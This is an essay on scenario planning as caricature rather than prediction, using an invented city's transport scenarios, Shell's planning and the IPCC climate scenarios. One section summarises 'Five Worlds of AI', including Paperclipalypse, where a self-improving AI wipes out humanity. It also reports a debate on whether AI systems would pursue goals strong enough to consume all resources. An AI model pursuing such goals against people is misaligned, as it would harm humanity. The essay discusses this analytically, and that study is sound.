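# Scenarios as caricatures, not predictions: how they coexist, merge and follow one another

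## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future might go, built from stated assumptions. Armies, oil companies, ministries and climate scientists write scenarios when they have to plan for a date too far off to forecast with much confidence. A study usually presents two to five scenarios together, called a scenario set, and its authors try to make them differ enough that a plan that suits one may fail in another.

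People who write scenarios tend to say that they are not predicting anything. *Scenarios Overview*, an introduction to the method, for example, says that scenarios describe what could happen, not what will or should. Some writers add that they exaggerate on purpose, as a caricaturist does. The disclaimer is hard to assess, partly because people use the word "scenario" for quite different things. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins found more than two dozen definitions in the literature and doubted that they had found them all.

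### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a city has to decide what transport to build for 2045, and its planners have written three scenarios. In Cars, private cars carry nearly all trips. In Fleets, shared vehicles carry them, and residents order rides from an operator instead of owning a vehicle. In Transit, rail and buses carry them. This report uses the invented city, with invented numbers, wherever a simple example helps.

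Now somebody asks what share of trips residents will make by private car in 2045.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and "prediction" means the same thing here. "Between 50 and 60 per cent, with a probability of 80 per cent" is a forecast, and in 2045 someone can count the trips and score it. One count is weak evidence of whether the 80 per cent was a good estimate, but over many such claims a careful forecaster's "80 per cent" should come true about four times in five.

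A projection is the output of a model under given assumptions. Suppose the planners assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, that fuel prices stay flat and that no new rail line opens, and their traffic model gives 64 per cent. If the city then opens a rail line in 2033 and the count in 2045 is 45 per cent, the projection has not failed, because it assumed no new line. To test it, the planners would have to rerun the model with the rail line included and check whether the result is near 45 per cent.

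A scenario is a story about how an outcome could come about. In Fleets, the share falls close to zero because insurers raise the price of driving yourself, the council turns kerbside parking into pick-up bays, and households sell the second car and later the first. The story also covers what else would be true in that city, such as bus routes that closed for lack of passengers and one operator with most of the market. The planners call Fleets plausible, meaning that it could happen given what they know, but they don't assign it a probability.

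The World Bank's glossary of climate terms defines a climate projection as what a model shows the climate doing if greenhouse gases follow the course set out in a given scenario. Turning a projection into a forecast takes no new calculation. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, states in its glossary entry for *prediction* that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone labels it "most likely". So the planners' 64 per cent could be a projection or a forecast, depending on what they are prepared to say about their assumptions.

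British road planning shows how loosely practitioners use the words "scenario" and "forecast". The Department for Transport's *Road Traffic Forecasts 2018* used scenarios and warned that its forecasts were not definitive predictions. The next edition, *National Road Traffic Projections 2022*, replaced "Forecasts" with "Projections" in the title and gave much the same warning. Its seven standard scenarios vary population, economic growth, behaviour, technology and decarbonisation, among other things. The RAC Foundation (2023), a motoring research charity, reported that traffic in England and Wales grows from 2025 to 2060 in all seven, by 8 to 54 per cent, with 22 per cent in the "core" scenario. Its headline, *Traffic expected to grow under all scenarios, DfT*, used the forecaster's word "expected", which is understandable because every scenario showed growth.

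TransportXtra's *Now we're talking*, a comment on the department's 2015 edition, explains how a set of scenarios can differ from a forecast with a wide margin of error. The margin of error surrounds a single trajectory that the forecaster claims to understand. Scenarios can follow different paths, because people make different choices, and may end in futures that differ in kind. Fleets, for example, is not a low estimate on the Cars trajectory, because different people own the vehicles, the streets look different, and the council has different things to regulate.

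### Kahn's reply to his critics

Most histories of the method begin with Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military in the 1950s. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he had left by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute. The fullest statement of what he wanted from scenarios is *The Use of Scenarios*, an undated Hudson Institute text in which a scenario describes "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged".

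Kahn lists several practical uses for scenarios. They break the habit of assuming the future will resemble the present. They make analysts work through details and dynamics that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. They can stand in for case histories where real ones are scarce, which is important when studying how a small war escalates into a large one. They can also illustrate a principle forcefully, "sometimes in oversimplified fashion", a remark that already contains the idea of caricature.

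Kahn also answered critics who thought that only a paranoid mind could come up with the plots and provocations in military scenarios. He said that the real world supplied such events and planners had to prepare for them. To those who thought scenarios could be so far from reality as to be useless, misleading and therefore dangerous, he replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". The future is partly unknowable, so critics cannot be sure that a given scenario is unrealistic. If one is, the fault lies with that scenario rather than with the method.

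This defence works well against the charge that a scenario is wrong, since nobody can refute Fleets by pointing out in 2045 that people still own cars. It is less effective against the critics' actual charge, that scenarios mislead, because a story that no one offered as a prediction can still give readers a distorted idea of what to worry about. Kahn's standard was that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it should behave as analysts think such people behave. But he did not want authors to keep to the most probable course of events, because history regularly produces sequences that most observers would have found implausible.

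### Two uncertainties crossed in a grid

Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell Française, the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, tried Kahn's approach on the French market and described the result in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). Two things about the market were uncertain. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might turn out to be plentiful or scarce. The French state might keep the rules that favoured national oil companies and held down Shell's share, or liberalise them to comply with European Community policy. Combining these outcomes gave four scenarios, dated 1970.

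To build a two-by-two grid, the author picks two uncertainties, reduces each to two contrasting outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Two uncertainties are a practical limit because each additional one doubles the number of stories, so three require eight and five require thirty-two. Wack's team found that even four scenarios, each as detailed as a normal Shell plan, would almost quadruple the work.

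The invented city's scenarios could come from such a grid, in which one uncertainty is who owns the vehicles and the other is what kind of service they provide.

| | Small vehicles, door to door | Large vehicles on fixed routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Households own them** | Cars | (no scenario: households do not buy trains) |
| **Operators own them** | Fleets | Transit |

The grid has four cells but yields only three scenarios, because nobody can tell a plausible story for one of them. Each axis has two ends and no middle, so a city where half the households own a car and the other half hire rides doesn't fit in any cell.

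Wack thought little of his first grid. Combining obvious uncertainties, he wrote, had led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The city's council would have the same trouble, because it already knows that it should build roads if Cars is coming and rail if Transit is coming. The grid spread anyway, and Bishop and colleagues report that consultants and their clients treat the Shell matrix, which they credit to Wack, as the default. Most practitioners, they report, do not know it is one of more than two dozen techniques. Wack's objection, however, was to crossing uncertainties that everybody could already see, and an author who has studied the system first may find a pair that managers had missed.

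### What Wack wanted instead

Wack went on to lead scenario work for the whole Shell group, and his idea of its purpose changed because the early sets had so little effect. Shell's top managers could not use the four global scenarios that opened the group's work, though Wack thought they were well made by ordinary standards because they covered a wide range and each was internally consistent. In September 1972 his team presented six more in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption occurred around 1975, while in the B family the world somehow found enough energy.

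Shell's planning team wrote the B scenarios so that managers would stop believing in them. One, called the "three miracles", required oil companies to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, producing countries to deplete their reserves willingly for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident to interrupt supply when there was no spare capacity left. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient finds at 30 per cent for each province. If the provinces were independent, the chance of sufficient finds in all of three given provinces would be less than 3 per cent.

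The presentation impressed people, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that his aim had been wrong. Managers make decisions using a mental model of their business, which he called their "microcosm", and a report that doesn't change this model won't change their behaviour. From then on, he wanted scenarios to make managers question how they saw the present. By that measure, a scenario succeeds if a refinery manager stops taking growth in demand for granted, whether or not the story comes true.

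Wack still forecast some events. He separated uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened (or almost certainly will) but whose consequences have yet to unfold. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, there is little doubt that something extraordinary will happen downstream at Benares within days. By 1973 he considered the oil disruption predetermined. His team did not know when it would come or how far prices would rise, but, he wrote, "we knew it would happen", and they built the 1973 scenarios around it before the embargo came that autumn. They also kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

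Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". That fairly describes Wack's aim, but it leaves out the largest element of the 1973 set, a firm forecast that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade. Wack was also writing about his own work twelve years later, when he knew how it had turned out. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, give some independent support to his view of what makes scenarios effective. They write that Shell's later sets, which senior leaders owned to a greater degree, had far deeper impact, though they were perhaps less farsighted.

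### Which question the author is answering

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by which of three questions the user wants to answer, with two types of scenario under each question.

| Question | Kind | Types within it | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Predictive | Forecasts; what-if scenarios | What share of trips will go by car in 2045? What will the share be if fuel doubles in price? |
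| What can happen? | Explorative | External (forces the user does not control); strategic (the user's own options) | How might people travel if operators offer very cheap rides? What might follow if the council closes the centre to cars? |
| How can a specific target be reached? | Normative | Preserving (within present structures); transformative (by changing them) | Can the city halve its transport emissions with cleaner cars, or must it rebuild around rail? |

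Scenarios in the first row are predictions, while those in the second and third rows are not. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call predictive work "scenarios", but they include it because many practitioners use the word that way. Because present usage, unlike Kahn's definition, doesn't rule out prediction, readers have to find out which question the author had in mind. For example, a statement that traffic will rise by a fifth if incomes grow as expected is a what-if scenario in this scheme, and it is also a conditional prediction.

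A normative scenario differs from a forecast for a different reason than an explorative one does. Its author starts from a future that somebody wants and works back to the steps that would lead there (planners call this backcasting), without claiming that anyone will take them.

van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, had drawn a finer map three years earlier. They examined about 70 scenario studies, compared 18 of them closely, and arranged what they found under three headings: why the authors did the project (to explore, or to support a decision), how they did it (by intuition and workshops, or by formal analysis and models), and what the scenarios contain (complex or simple). Under these they list 14 characteristics, such as time scale, spatial scale and type of data. Their terms do not map neatly onto the later scheme. They call scenarios of probable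 futures "normative", along with scenarios of preferable ones, where Börjeson and colleagues would call the probable ones predictive.

A single set can mix descriptive and normative scenarios. In a study of land use in the Netherlands in 2030, researchers wrote three descriptive scenarios and presented them to the housing minister who had commissioned the work. She asked for a fourth, normative scenario that incorporated current strategy. Comparing the four would have meant comparing three things that might happen with one that the ministry wanted.

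### End states and paths

Of the 14 characteristics, the one that matters most when scenarios mix or follow one another is whether a scenario describes a state of affairs at a date or the chain of events that leads there. Van Notten and colleagues compare the first kind to photos and the second to films. Bishop and colleagues call them end-state and chain scenarios. End-state scenarios include the "day in the life" piece, and chain scenarios are also called "future histories". Kahn's definition describes the chain kind, since it refers to a sequence of events. In *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, PBL (2019) adopted a broad definition for Dutch government planning, covering both possible futures and the developments that may lead to them.

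A scenario grid gives its author only the basic logic of each end state, and the author must still work out the path that leads there. Bishop and colleagues remark that most methods include very little guidance on writing the story itself. An author in a hurry may therefore publish four descriptions of end states, each with only a paragraph on how it came about.

If Transit is only a picture of 2045, with trams on every main road and few cars, it leaves open what happens before then. It could describe a city that began laying track in 2027, or one that switched to shared fleets in the 2030s, found its streets jammed with them, and then turned to rail. A council choosing what to build in 2030 would need to know which of these paths the city was on.

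## Scenarios as caricatures

Kahn thought that a scenario could make a point forcefully by oversimplifying it. This raises the question of how a description that its author knows to be false can teach anybody about the real world. Economists face the same question, since they reason about perfectly rational buyers and perfectly competitive markets that nobody has observed. In *Economic Models*, the philosopher Gibbard and the economist Varian (1978) addressed it by distinguishing models that approximate reality from models that caricature it.

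An approximation distorts as little as possible. Someone working out how fast a steel ball falls from a roof can assume that there is no air, because air slows the ball so little that the answer is still nearly right. For a feather, the same assumption gives a useless answer. According to Gibbard and Varian, the user of an approximation claims that the conclusion is nearly right because the assumptions are nearly right. More precisely, if the conclusion has to be accurate to within ε, the user claims that the assumptions are accurate to within some δ, and that whenever assumptions are that accurate, in any situation to which someone could apply the model, the conclusion is accurate to within ε.

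Modelers choose a caricature's assumptions "to exaggerate or isolate some feature of reality", because a model that gave the feature its true size might hide its effects. Gibbard and Varian say that deliberate distortion can show what one factor does on its own and whether a conclusion survives when the caricature changes. They admit that the line between caricatures and models meant to keep distortion small is blurred and depends on what the investigator intends.

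### A degree that teaches nothing

One of their examples is Michael Spence's 1974 work on education. Employers may want graduates because college teaches useful skills, but also because people who can get a degree tend to do the job well. To study this sorting effect alone, Spence started with a model in which education adds nothing to a worker's productivity. He didn't believe this or think it was the best simple approximation.

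In an invented example, half of all workers produce 100 over a career and half produce 50, and employers can't tell them apart. A degree costs an able worker 30 in money and effort and a less able worker 60. If employers pay graduates 100 and everyone else 50, an able worker who studies ends up with 70, which is better than 50. A less able worker who studied would end up with 40, so he doesn't. Employers find that graduates are twice as productive and go on paying them twice as much. Yet if nobody studied, employers could pay everyone the average of 75, and both groups would be better off, because the money and effort spent on degrees doesn't raise output.

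If Spence had also let college teach something, part of the graduates' higher pay would have come from skill, and readers would have found it harder to see that sorting alone can produce a pay gap. The model supports a claim about a tendency, that people may have a reason to spend more on degrees than is useful. It can't show how much more, and it doesn't show that universities teach nothing.

Readers have to scale down the conclusions of a caricature as well as its assumptions. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which only the owner knows how good a car is. At any price p, owners sell only if their car is worth less than p to them, and the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so they expect to get 3p/4 for their p, and nobody buys. In reality people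 do buy used cars, but Sugden takes the model to show, in extreme form, a real tendency for hidden defects to lower the quality of the cars traded.

A council should read the planners' Fleets scenario as a caricature too. It shouldn't plan for a city with almost no private cars, but it might study what happens to bus routes as shared vehicles take more of the trips.

### Changing the caricature

A conclusion may come from the way the author exaggerated a feature rather than from the feature itself. Gibbard and Varian therefore want conclusions to be robust, meaning that they don't depend on the details of the assumptions. They suggest trying very different caricatures of the same piece of reality. The standard model of the firm, for example, has managers who maximise profit perfectly, which exaggerates their ability. In another family of models, managers make mistakes, but competition drives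 the worst firms out of business. Industries in the two kinds of model behave similarly over the long run, so an economist can rely on that behaviour without believing that managers are perfect.

The city's planners could do this with Fleets, in which one operator has most of the market. They could write a second version in which people share cars through several hundred neighbourhood clubs. Both versions exaggerate the fact that some people already travel in vehicles they don't own. With clubs, the council no longer has to bargain with a near-monopolist, but in both versions the streets need less room for parking and more places to stop. The council therefore has better grounds for redesigning its kerbs than for drafting rules against a monopoly.

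Morgan and Knuuttila (2008), in *Models and Modelling in Economics*, a survey of the philosophy of the subject, doubt that this is very reassuring. Robustness counts for most when independent methods, such as observation, experiment and mathematical derivation, lead to the same result. But economists usually compare models that derive from the same earlier model and differ in a couple of assumptions. Two versions of Fleets that the same planners wrote in the same workshop also lack independence, probably to a greater degree.

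Sugden illustrates a more basic objection with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling told his readers to scatter dimes and pennies over an 8-by-8 board, leaving some squares empty. If a coin has too few neighbours of its own kind (less than a third, say), the reader moves it to the nearest empty square where it has enough. Sharply separated blocks of dimes and pennies tend to form even when the requirement is quite weak. Sugden tried this on a computer with different thresholds and kept getting the same result, and he is fairly confident that a board of triangles or hexagons would also produce it. But these findings are all about boards, and trying more boards doesn't justify the further inference to real cities.

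### What changes when the model is a scenario

Gibbard and Varian wrote about economic models, mainly the simple ones that theorists build. Calling a scenario a caricature in their sense is an analogy, and parts of it don't hold.

Economists use a model in this sense to answer a "what would happen if" question by deduction. Anyone who accepts the costs and wages in the example about degrees has to accept that only able workers study. Nothing in the Fleets scenario follows so strictly. The council turns parking spaces into pick-up bays, but it could have built car parks instead. When the planners change one assumption, they can't calculate what else would change, so they rewrite the story using their own judgement. A robustness test on a scenario therefore partly tests whether the planners still hold the same beliefs. Scenarios that feed a quantitative model, like those in the British road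 traffic projections, are closer to the economists' models, at least for the quantities that are calculated.

A scenario also names a place and a date. For Gibbard and Varian, a model on its own describes no particular situation, so it is neither true nor false. The theory of the firm yields true or false statements only when somebody applies it to, say, General Motors. Fleets is about one city in 2045 from its first line, so its statements can already be false. Calling it a caricature excuses the exaggerated details, but the author still claims that the conclusion shows a real tendency in that city, and that claim may be wrong.

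Another advantage economists often have is that they can observe what they want to explain. Sugden describes their reasoning in three steps. In the model, a certain cause produces a certain pattern. Both the cause and the pattern occur in the real world. So there is reason to believe that the cause produces the pattern there too. Schelling, for example, could point to segregated American cities. Nobody has seen the city of 2045, so the planners have to infer the pattern from the cause. Sugden lists this as a separate form of argument, which he calls "prediction".

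His own view of models fits scenarios better in some ways than the idea of caricature. He thinks models like Akerlof's and Schelling's describe worlds that could have been real, much as a realistic novel does. Readers of a novel don't mind that the events never happened, but they do object when somebody acts out of character, and Kahn held the people in a scenario to much the same standard.

However, it is hard for a scenario to be both credible and exaggerated. A city with almost no private cars shows clearly what a dominant operator could do to fares, but it is harder to believe in than a city where half the households have kept a car. Authors who call their scenarios both plausible and caricatured can answer that the insurers, councillors and households behave credibly at every step, and only the extent of the change is exaggerated. That seems fair, provided the authors say which numbers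 they have inflated.

### Weber's ideal types

Max Weber, the German sociologist, had proposed a related tool for historians in 1904. A historian builds what Weber called an ideal type by exaggerating some traits of real cases and combining them into a consistent picture. In the real cases, these traits are usually incomplete and mixed with others. One of Weber's examples is the "city economy" of the Middle Ages, which is not an average of medieval cities and may not match any of them. The historian compares each actual city with this picture to see how far the city departs from it. Weber used "ideal" to mean pure, and he distinguished this from how things ought to be. Morgan and Knuuttila find the same kind of exaggeration in the caricatures of Gibbard and Varian.

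Suppose the count in 2045 finds that residents make 50 per cent of their trips by private car. Cars was wrong as a forecast, since it had nearly all trips going by car, but it can still be useful as an ideal type. The planners can go through its assumptions about fuel, parking and insurance to look for the reason half the trips were made some other way. They had no reason to expect a pure scenario, meaning that one scenario in the set comes true everywhere, without elements of the others.

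Weber also warned historians not to force events into the type, or to treat the type as something that drives events. Planners could easily make the same mistakes. For example, they might explain a fall in car ownership by saying that the city is "moving into Fleets", when Fleets is only their name for a group of changes that includes the fall. Weber's historians could compare the type with real cities, but the planners' future city doesn't exist yet, so they have to wait for it or rely on what they can observe now.

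### Five worlds of AI

In their 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak are unusually open about writing scenarios as extremes. They say they aren't trying to be exhaustive, and they don't assign probabilities. They also allow that humanity may end up in a mixture of the worlds or in none of them, or may shift from one to another. The way they built the set doesn't depend on how well their 2023 assumptions about AI have aged.

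| World | What happens with AI | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress runs out of steam, or AI costs too much to use for most jobs | Not much depends on it |
| Futurama | A revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with AI as a tool and large benefits overall | Keep the good uses ahead of the bad, and stop a few firms or governments from gathering all the power |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology, but with mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite | (this is the outcome that regulation in Futurama should prevent) |
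| Singularia | AI improves itself without needing people, and treats them kindly | Superfluous, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | AI improves itself without needing people, and they die out | Probably futile, short of a worldwide ban with military force behind it |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions but end in opposite ways, so what the technology can do doesn't settle whether most people gain from it. The authors add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same one AI-Dystopia. Singularia and Paperclipalypse also rest on similar technical assumptions, and their outcomes depend on how the AI systems treat people. Because the outcomes in each pair are so far apart, readers can easily see that something besides technical progress has to explain the difference. They could miss this in a more moderate story, with some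 gains and some losses.

The advice on regulation, however, changes completely from one scenario to the next. Aaronson and Barak say that the practical impact of regulation depends largely on which scenarios "we consider most likely". They don't give probabilities, so a legislator who wants to use the scenarios has to supply them.

They borrowed the format from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, had described five worlds that differ in how hard the problems in a class called NP turn out to be. These are the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly once it has them. A short series of questions separates the worlds:

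- Can a computer also solve all these problems quickly? If so, we live in Algorithmica.
- If not, are the hard cases so rare that even finding one is difficult? Then we live in Heuristica.
- If hard cases are easy to come by, are there one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse? If there are none, we live in Pessiland. There, as *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a blog post on the paper, explains, we can easily create hard problems but not hard problems to which we know the solution.
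- If one-way functions exist, can two strangers agree on a secret while others listen to everything they send? If they can't, we live in Minicrypt, and if they can, in Cryptomania.

The answers to Impagliazzo's questions are mathematical facts, so his worlds exclude one another and we have always lived in the same one without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak point out that their AI worlds differ in this respect, because the effect of AI also depends on human discoveries and on social and legal matters. Given Impagliazzo's definitions, a proof that ruled out four of his worlds would establish the fifth, but ruling out four of the AI worlds would not show that the remaining one is coming, since the future might be a mixture or something that neither of them thought of.

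The contrast is a little less sharp than Aaronson and Barak suggest. They say that Impagliazzo's paper, like theirs, doesn't try to be exhaustive, but he writes that his conditions "basically cover all eventualities". His division is also tidy partly because he sets aside awkward cases, such as an algorithm that is fast for some input sizes and slow for others, which could move us from one world to another as technology advanced.

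### Selective or fictional

Russell Dancy, commenting in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* as Gibbard and Varian's paper, thought they had answered a complaint that nobody was making. The critics of mainstream economics knew that models are selective, and some of them used models too. They objected that the mainstream models were bad, "not selective but fictional".

Dancy's objection applies to scenarios as well. If a reader complains that Fleets is exaggerated, the planners can reply that they meant it to be, but that reply doesn't help if the complaint is that Fleets depicts something that isn't there at all. A caricaturist may draw a politician's nose at five times its size, but the exaggerated feature has to be one the politician actually has. Sugden likewise says that the ingredients of a caricature must come from the reality it depicts.

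Enlarging a feature can be hard to distinguish from inventing one. Morgan and Knuuttila discuss Morgan's argument that caricature adds features as well as magnifying them. One example is Frank Knight's 1921 assumption that people have perfect information. An economist who removes ignorance from a person also has to say what somebody who knows everything would be like, and such a person might have no need to reason at all. Knight later compared this person to a slot machine. Similarly, if the planners remove private cars from their city, they have to invent the firm that replaces the cars, with its fares and its dealings with the council, and much of that will have no counterpart in the present.

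Dancy's objection and the idea of robustness suggest two questions for any author who calls a scenario a caricature: which real feature does it exaggerate, and which of its conclusions would survive if someone exaggerated that feature differently? An author who can't answer the first question has written fiction in Dancy's sense. An author who can answer only the first may have written a story worth reading, but has given no reason to act on its conclusions rather than those of another caricature.

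An exchange in the comments under Aaronson and Barak's post concerned both questions. In the best-known version of Paperclipalypse, an AI system has a strong but oddly specific goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and people are in the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a worldwide halt to the development of such systems, objected that the story doesn't need a specific goal. A system might have thousands of desires, most of them easily satisfied, he argued, but if the rest required all the nearby galaxies, there would still be no room for people. He was claiming, in effect, that a different caricature leads to the same conclusion.

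Barak replied that a thousand strong goals are basically the same as one, because in both cases the system would pursue them so strongly that it would use up everything within reach. He doubted that AI systems would be like that. People have learned to preserve resources and other species, he argued, and a system that can't foresee the distant future would also have reason to be cautious. He and Yudkowsky agreed that the paperclips don't matter, but they disagreed about whether goals that strong exaggerate something AI systems would really have.

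## Can a scenario avoid being a prediction?

Authors who say that a scenario isn't a prediction rarely spell out their reasons, but the argument usually runs roughly like this:

1. A detailed story about the future is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.
2. A story can be useful without being probable.
3. So nobody should score a scenario as if it were a forecast.

Both premises are true, and the conclusion follows if it is about scoring the story as a whole. The premises don't show that a scenario makes no claim about how likely anything is, though authors often interpret the conclusion that way.

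### Ten likely steps

Suppose the planners write Fleets as a chain of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. With twenty steps it would be about 1 per cent. The steps don't have to be independent, because each 80 per cent already takes the earlier steps into account.

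According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, any specific scenario with many features has, mathematically, a "vanishingly small probability".

The planners may still have picked the most probable story. Suppose now, for simplicity, that the ten steps are independent. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of steps that happen and steps that fail, the most probable is the one in which all ten happen, at 11 per cent. Any particular story with one failure has a probability of only 2.7 per cent. But exactly two steps can fail in 45 ways, which together have a probability of 30 per cent. The chance that at least eight of the ten steps happen is 68 per cent. So the council should bet against Fleets happening exactly as written, but it could reasonably bet on something close to it.

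The premise about usefulness is easier to accept. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Health and safety regulators and national security planners routinely prepare for events they think are much less than 1 per cent likely. A story can even be useful because it is improbable, as Wack's "three miracles" scenario was meant to be.

### What the choice of stories implies

The planners could have written thousands of stories about the city, including one in which most residents commute by canal. By offering the council just Cars, Fleets and Transit, they have told it that only these three deserve its time. They must have left out the canal story partly because they consider it too unlikely.

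*Global-Change Scenarios* says that developers have to think any scenario likely enough to be worth writing and studying. Even extreme events have to be likely enough to deserve attention, given how much harm they would do. The report's example is a study of coastal impacts that has to decide whether to include a sea-level rise of five metres this century, as well as one of half a metre. The larger rise could happen if a major ice sheet disappeared. Including it may lead readers to think it more probable than they should, because it is vivid or because they assume the developers wouldn't have included it otherwise.

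Those readers would be inferring too much. Planners can include a possible disaster at a much lower probability than they would require for a minor nuisance, so readers can infer that its probability and harm together are large enough to justify including it, but not how probable it is. Planners also include a few scenarios for other reasons, as they did with the three miracles. Still, they can't say they have no view about likelihood, since they used one to leave out the canals.

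Scenario writers also judge likelihood when they call a scenario internally consistent. At a minimum, the term means that the parts don't contradict each other. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, writers usually mean much more than this, that some developments tend to go together. Someone who finds fast growth in both the economy and energy use more consistent than fast economic growth alone is saying that the first combination is more likely. The planners made the same kind of judgment when they left a cell of their grid empty because households don't buy trains.

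The council then has to weigh the stories to decide what to do. Suppose a car park costs 40 million and will be worth 100 million if most trips in 2045 are by private car, and nothing if they aren't. If the council cares only about the average result, it should build when the probability of the car-heavy future is above 40 per cent. It may never discuss a probability, but if it builds after thinking it through, it has treated that future as at least 40 per cent likely.

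If the planners don't say how likely the scenarios are, somebody else will, often badly. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the common habit of treating the middle one of three quantitative scenarios as a confident projection. Many developers try to provide an even number of scenarios so that there is no middle one to pick.

### The quarrel over the climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. They started the most thorough argument over whether a scenario can avoid being a prediction. The IPCC presented scenarios as a help with systems that are inherently unpredictable or scientifically very uncertain. The developers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. They decided at the outset not to give any probabilities,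 partly because they were following Shell's method of starting from storylines.

Critics found this hard to accept, since emissions were the figures everyone wanted from the report. In the scenario called A2, the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in B1 it emits 5.2 billion. Critics asked how likely it was that emissions would be above the A2 figure or below the B1 figure, and whether the 40 scenarios together covered 90 per cent of the possibilities, 99 per cent or all of them. The developers replied that the six scenarios they had highlighted were all "equally sound", which they said did not mean equally likely, but they didn't explain what it did mean.

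Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, asked for probabilities in *Nature* in 2001. He later explained in The New Republic's *TNR Q&A* that deciding what to do about a risk requires some idea of the risk, which is "probability times consequence". He said that a probability about the future is subjective but can still be expert.

The lack of probabilities for the scenarios hindered Schneider (2003) in a calculation he presented to a US Senate committee. Scientists don't know exactly how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, a quantity called climate sensitivity. One estimate gave a 10 per cent chance that it is 1.1 °C or less, an even chance that it is above or below 2.0 °C, and a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 6.8 °C. Schneider and his co-workers combined these three values with two IPCC scenarios to produce six curves of future warming. A1FI has very high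 emissions from fossil fuels, while A1T describes a similar world in which clean technology spreads quickly. In A1FI, the middle and high sensitivities both took warming past 3.5 °C, the level Schneider had chosen to call dangerous, before 2100.

Schneider couldn't say how likely the world is to pass 3.5 °C, because he had probabilities for climate sensitivity but none for the two emissions scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 60 per cent in A1FI and 20 per cent in A1T, and that one of the two scenarios must happen. If A1FI has probability q, the overall chance is 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q). This gives 24 per cent when q is 10 per cent and 56 per cent when q is 90 per cent. Research on climate sensitivity can't narrow that range without some view about q. Schneider called forming such a view the next step for research, though he expected the answers to remain controversial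 and dependent on their assumptions for a considerable time.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) had refused his request within weeks, in a *Nature* article titled *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. The two wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the longer defence in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accepted probabilities for some quantities, and included a distribution for climate sensitivity that one of them had helped to derive from temperature records going back to 1856. But they objected to assigning probabilities to population, economic growth and technology, because these influence each other in ways that may change. Using past frequencies as a guide assumes that the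 twenty-first century will resemble the twentieth, even though the twentieth did not much resemble the nineteenth.

Lempert and his co-authors call it deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the results. They expected that if experts were asked for probabilities anyway, the numbers might describe the world badly, and governments that relied on them would prepare for too few outcomes. They also expected politicians to give most credence to the experts whose numbers suited their existing views.

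Another objection is that a government asking how probable an emissions scenario is may be asking what governments will decide, itself included. Part of the difference between A1FI and A1T, for example, is policy, as Schneider himself pointed out to the senators. *Global-Change Scenarios* doubts that this matters much for global emissions, because the scenarios would have to influence their readers very strongly, and those readers would have to influence the world very strongly. It takes the problem more seriously when scenario developers work closely with the officials who will set national policy. A government can avoid most of the problem by using conditional probabilities, asking how probable high emissions are if it passes a certain law and how probable they are if it doesn't.

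IPCC (2007) reported both sides of the disagreement without settling it. One side held that experts should assign the probabilities, because otherwise decision-makers will do it themselves without any training in avoiding bias. The other held that experts' numbers may misrepresent what they don't know. The IPCC's definitions were less neutral. It wrote that projections may come with probabilities, while "scenarios do not ascribe likelihoods". But a water company can't tell from that definition whether to build for A2 or for B1.

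The way people used the scenarios supports Schneider on one point. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many users assumed the probabilities they needed, either by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Counting is a particularly poor method, because the number of high-emission scenarios depends on how many the modellers happened to write. The report offered 40 scenarios, but most later analyses used only two or three, so the analysts were choosing among them on some basis. This doesn't show that experts would have given accurate probabilities, but the alternative for governments was other people's guesses.

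### Turning the question round

Lempert and colleagues proposed that analysts start with a policy, rather than choose the best one by first estimating how likely each future is. The analysts run the policy through a large number of futures and look for those in which it does badly. They then work out how probable those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

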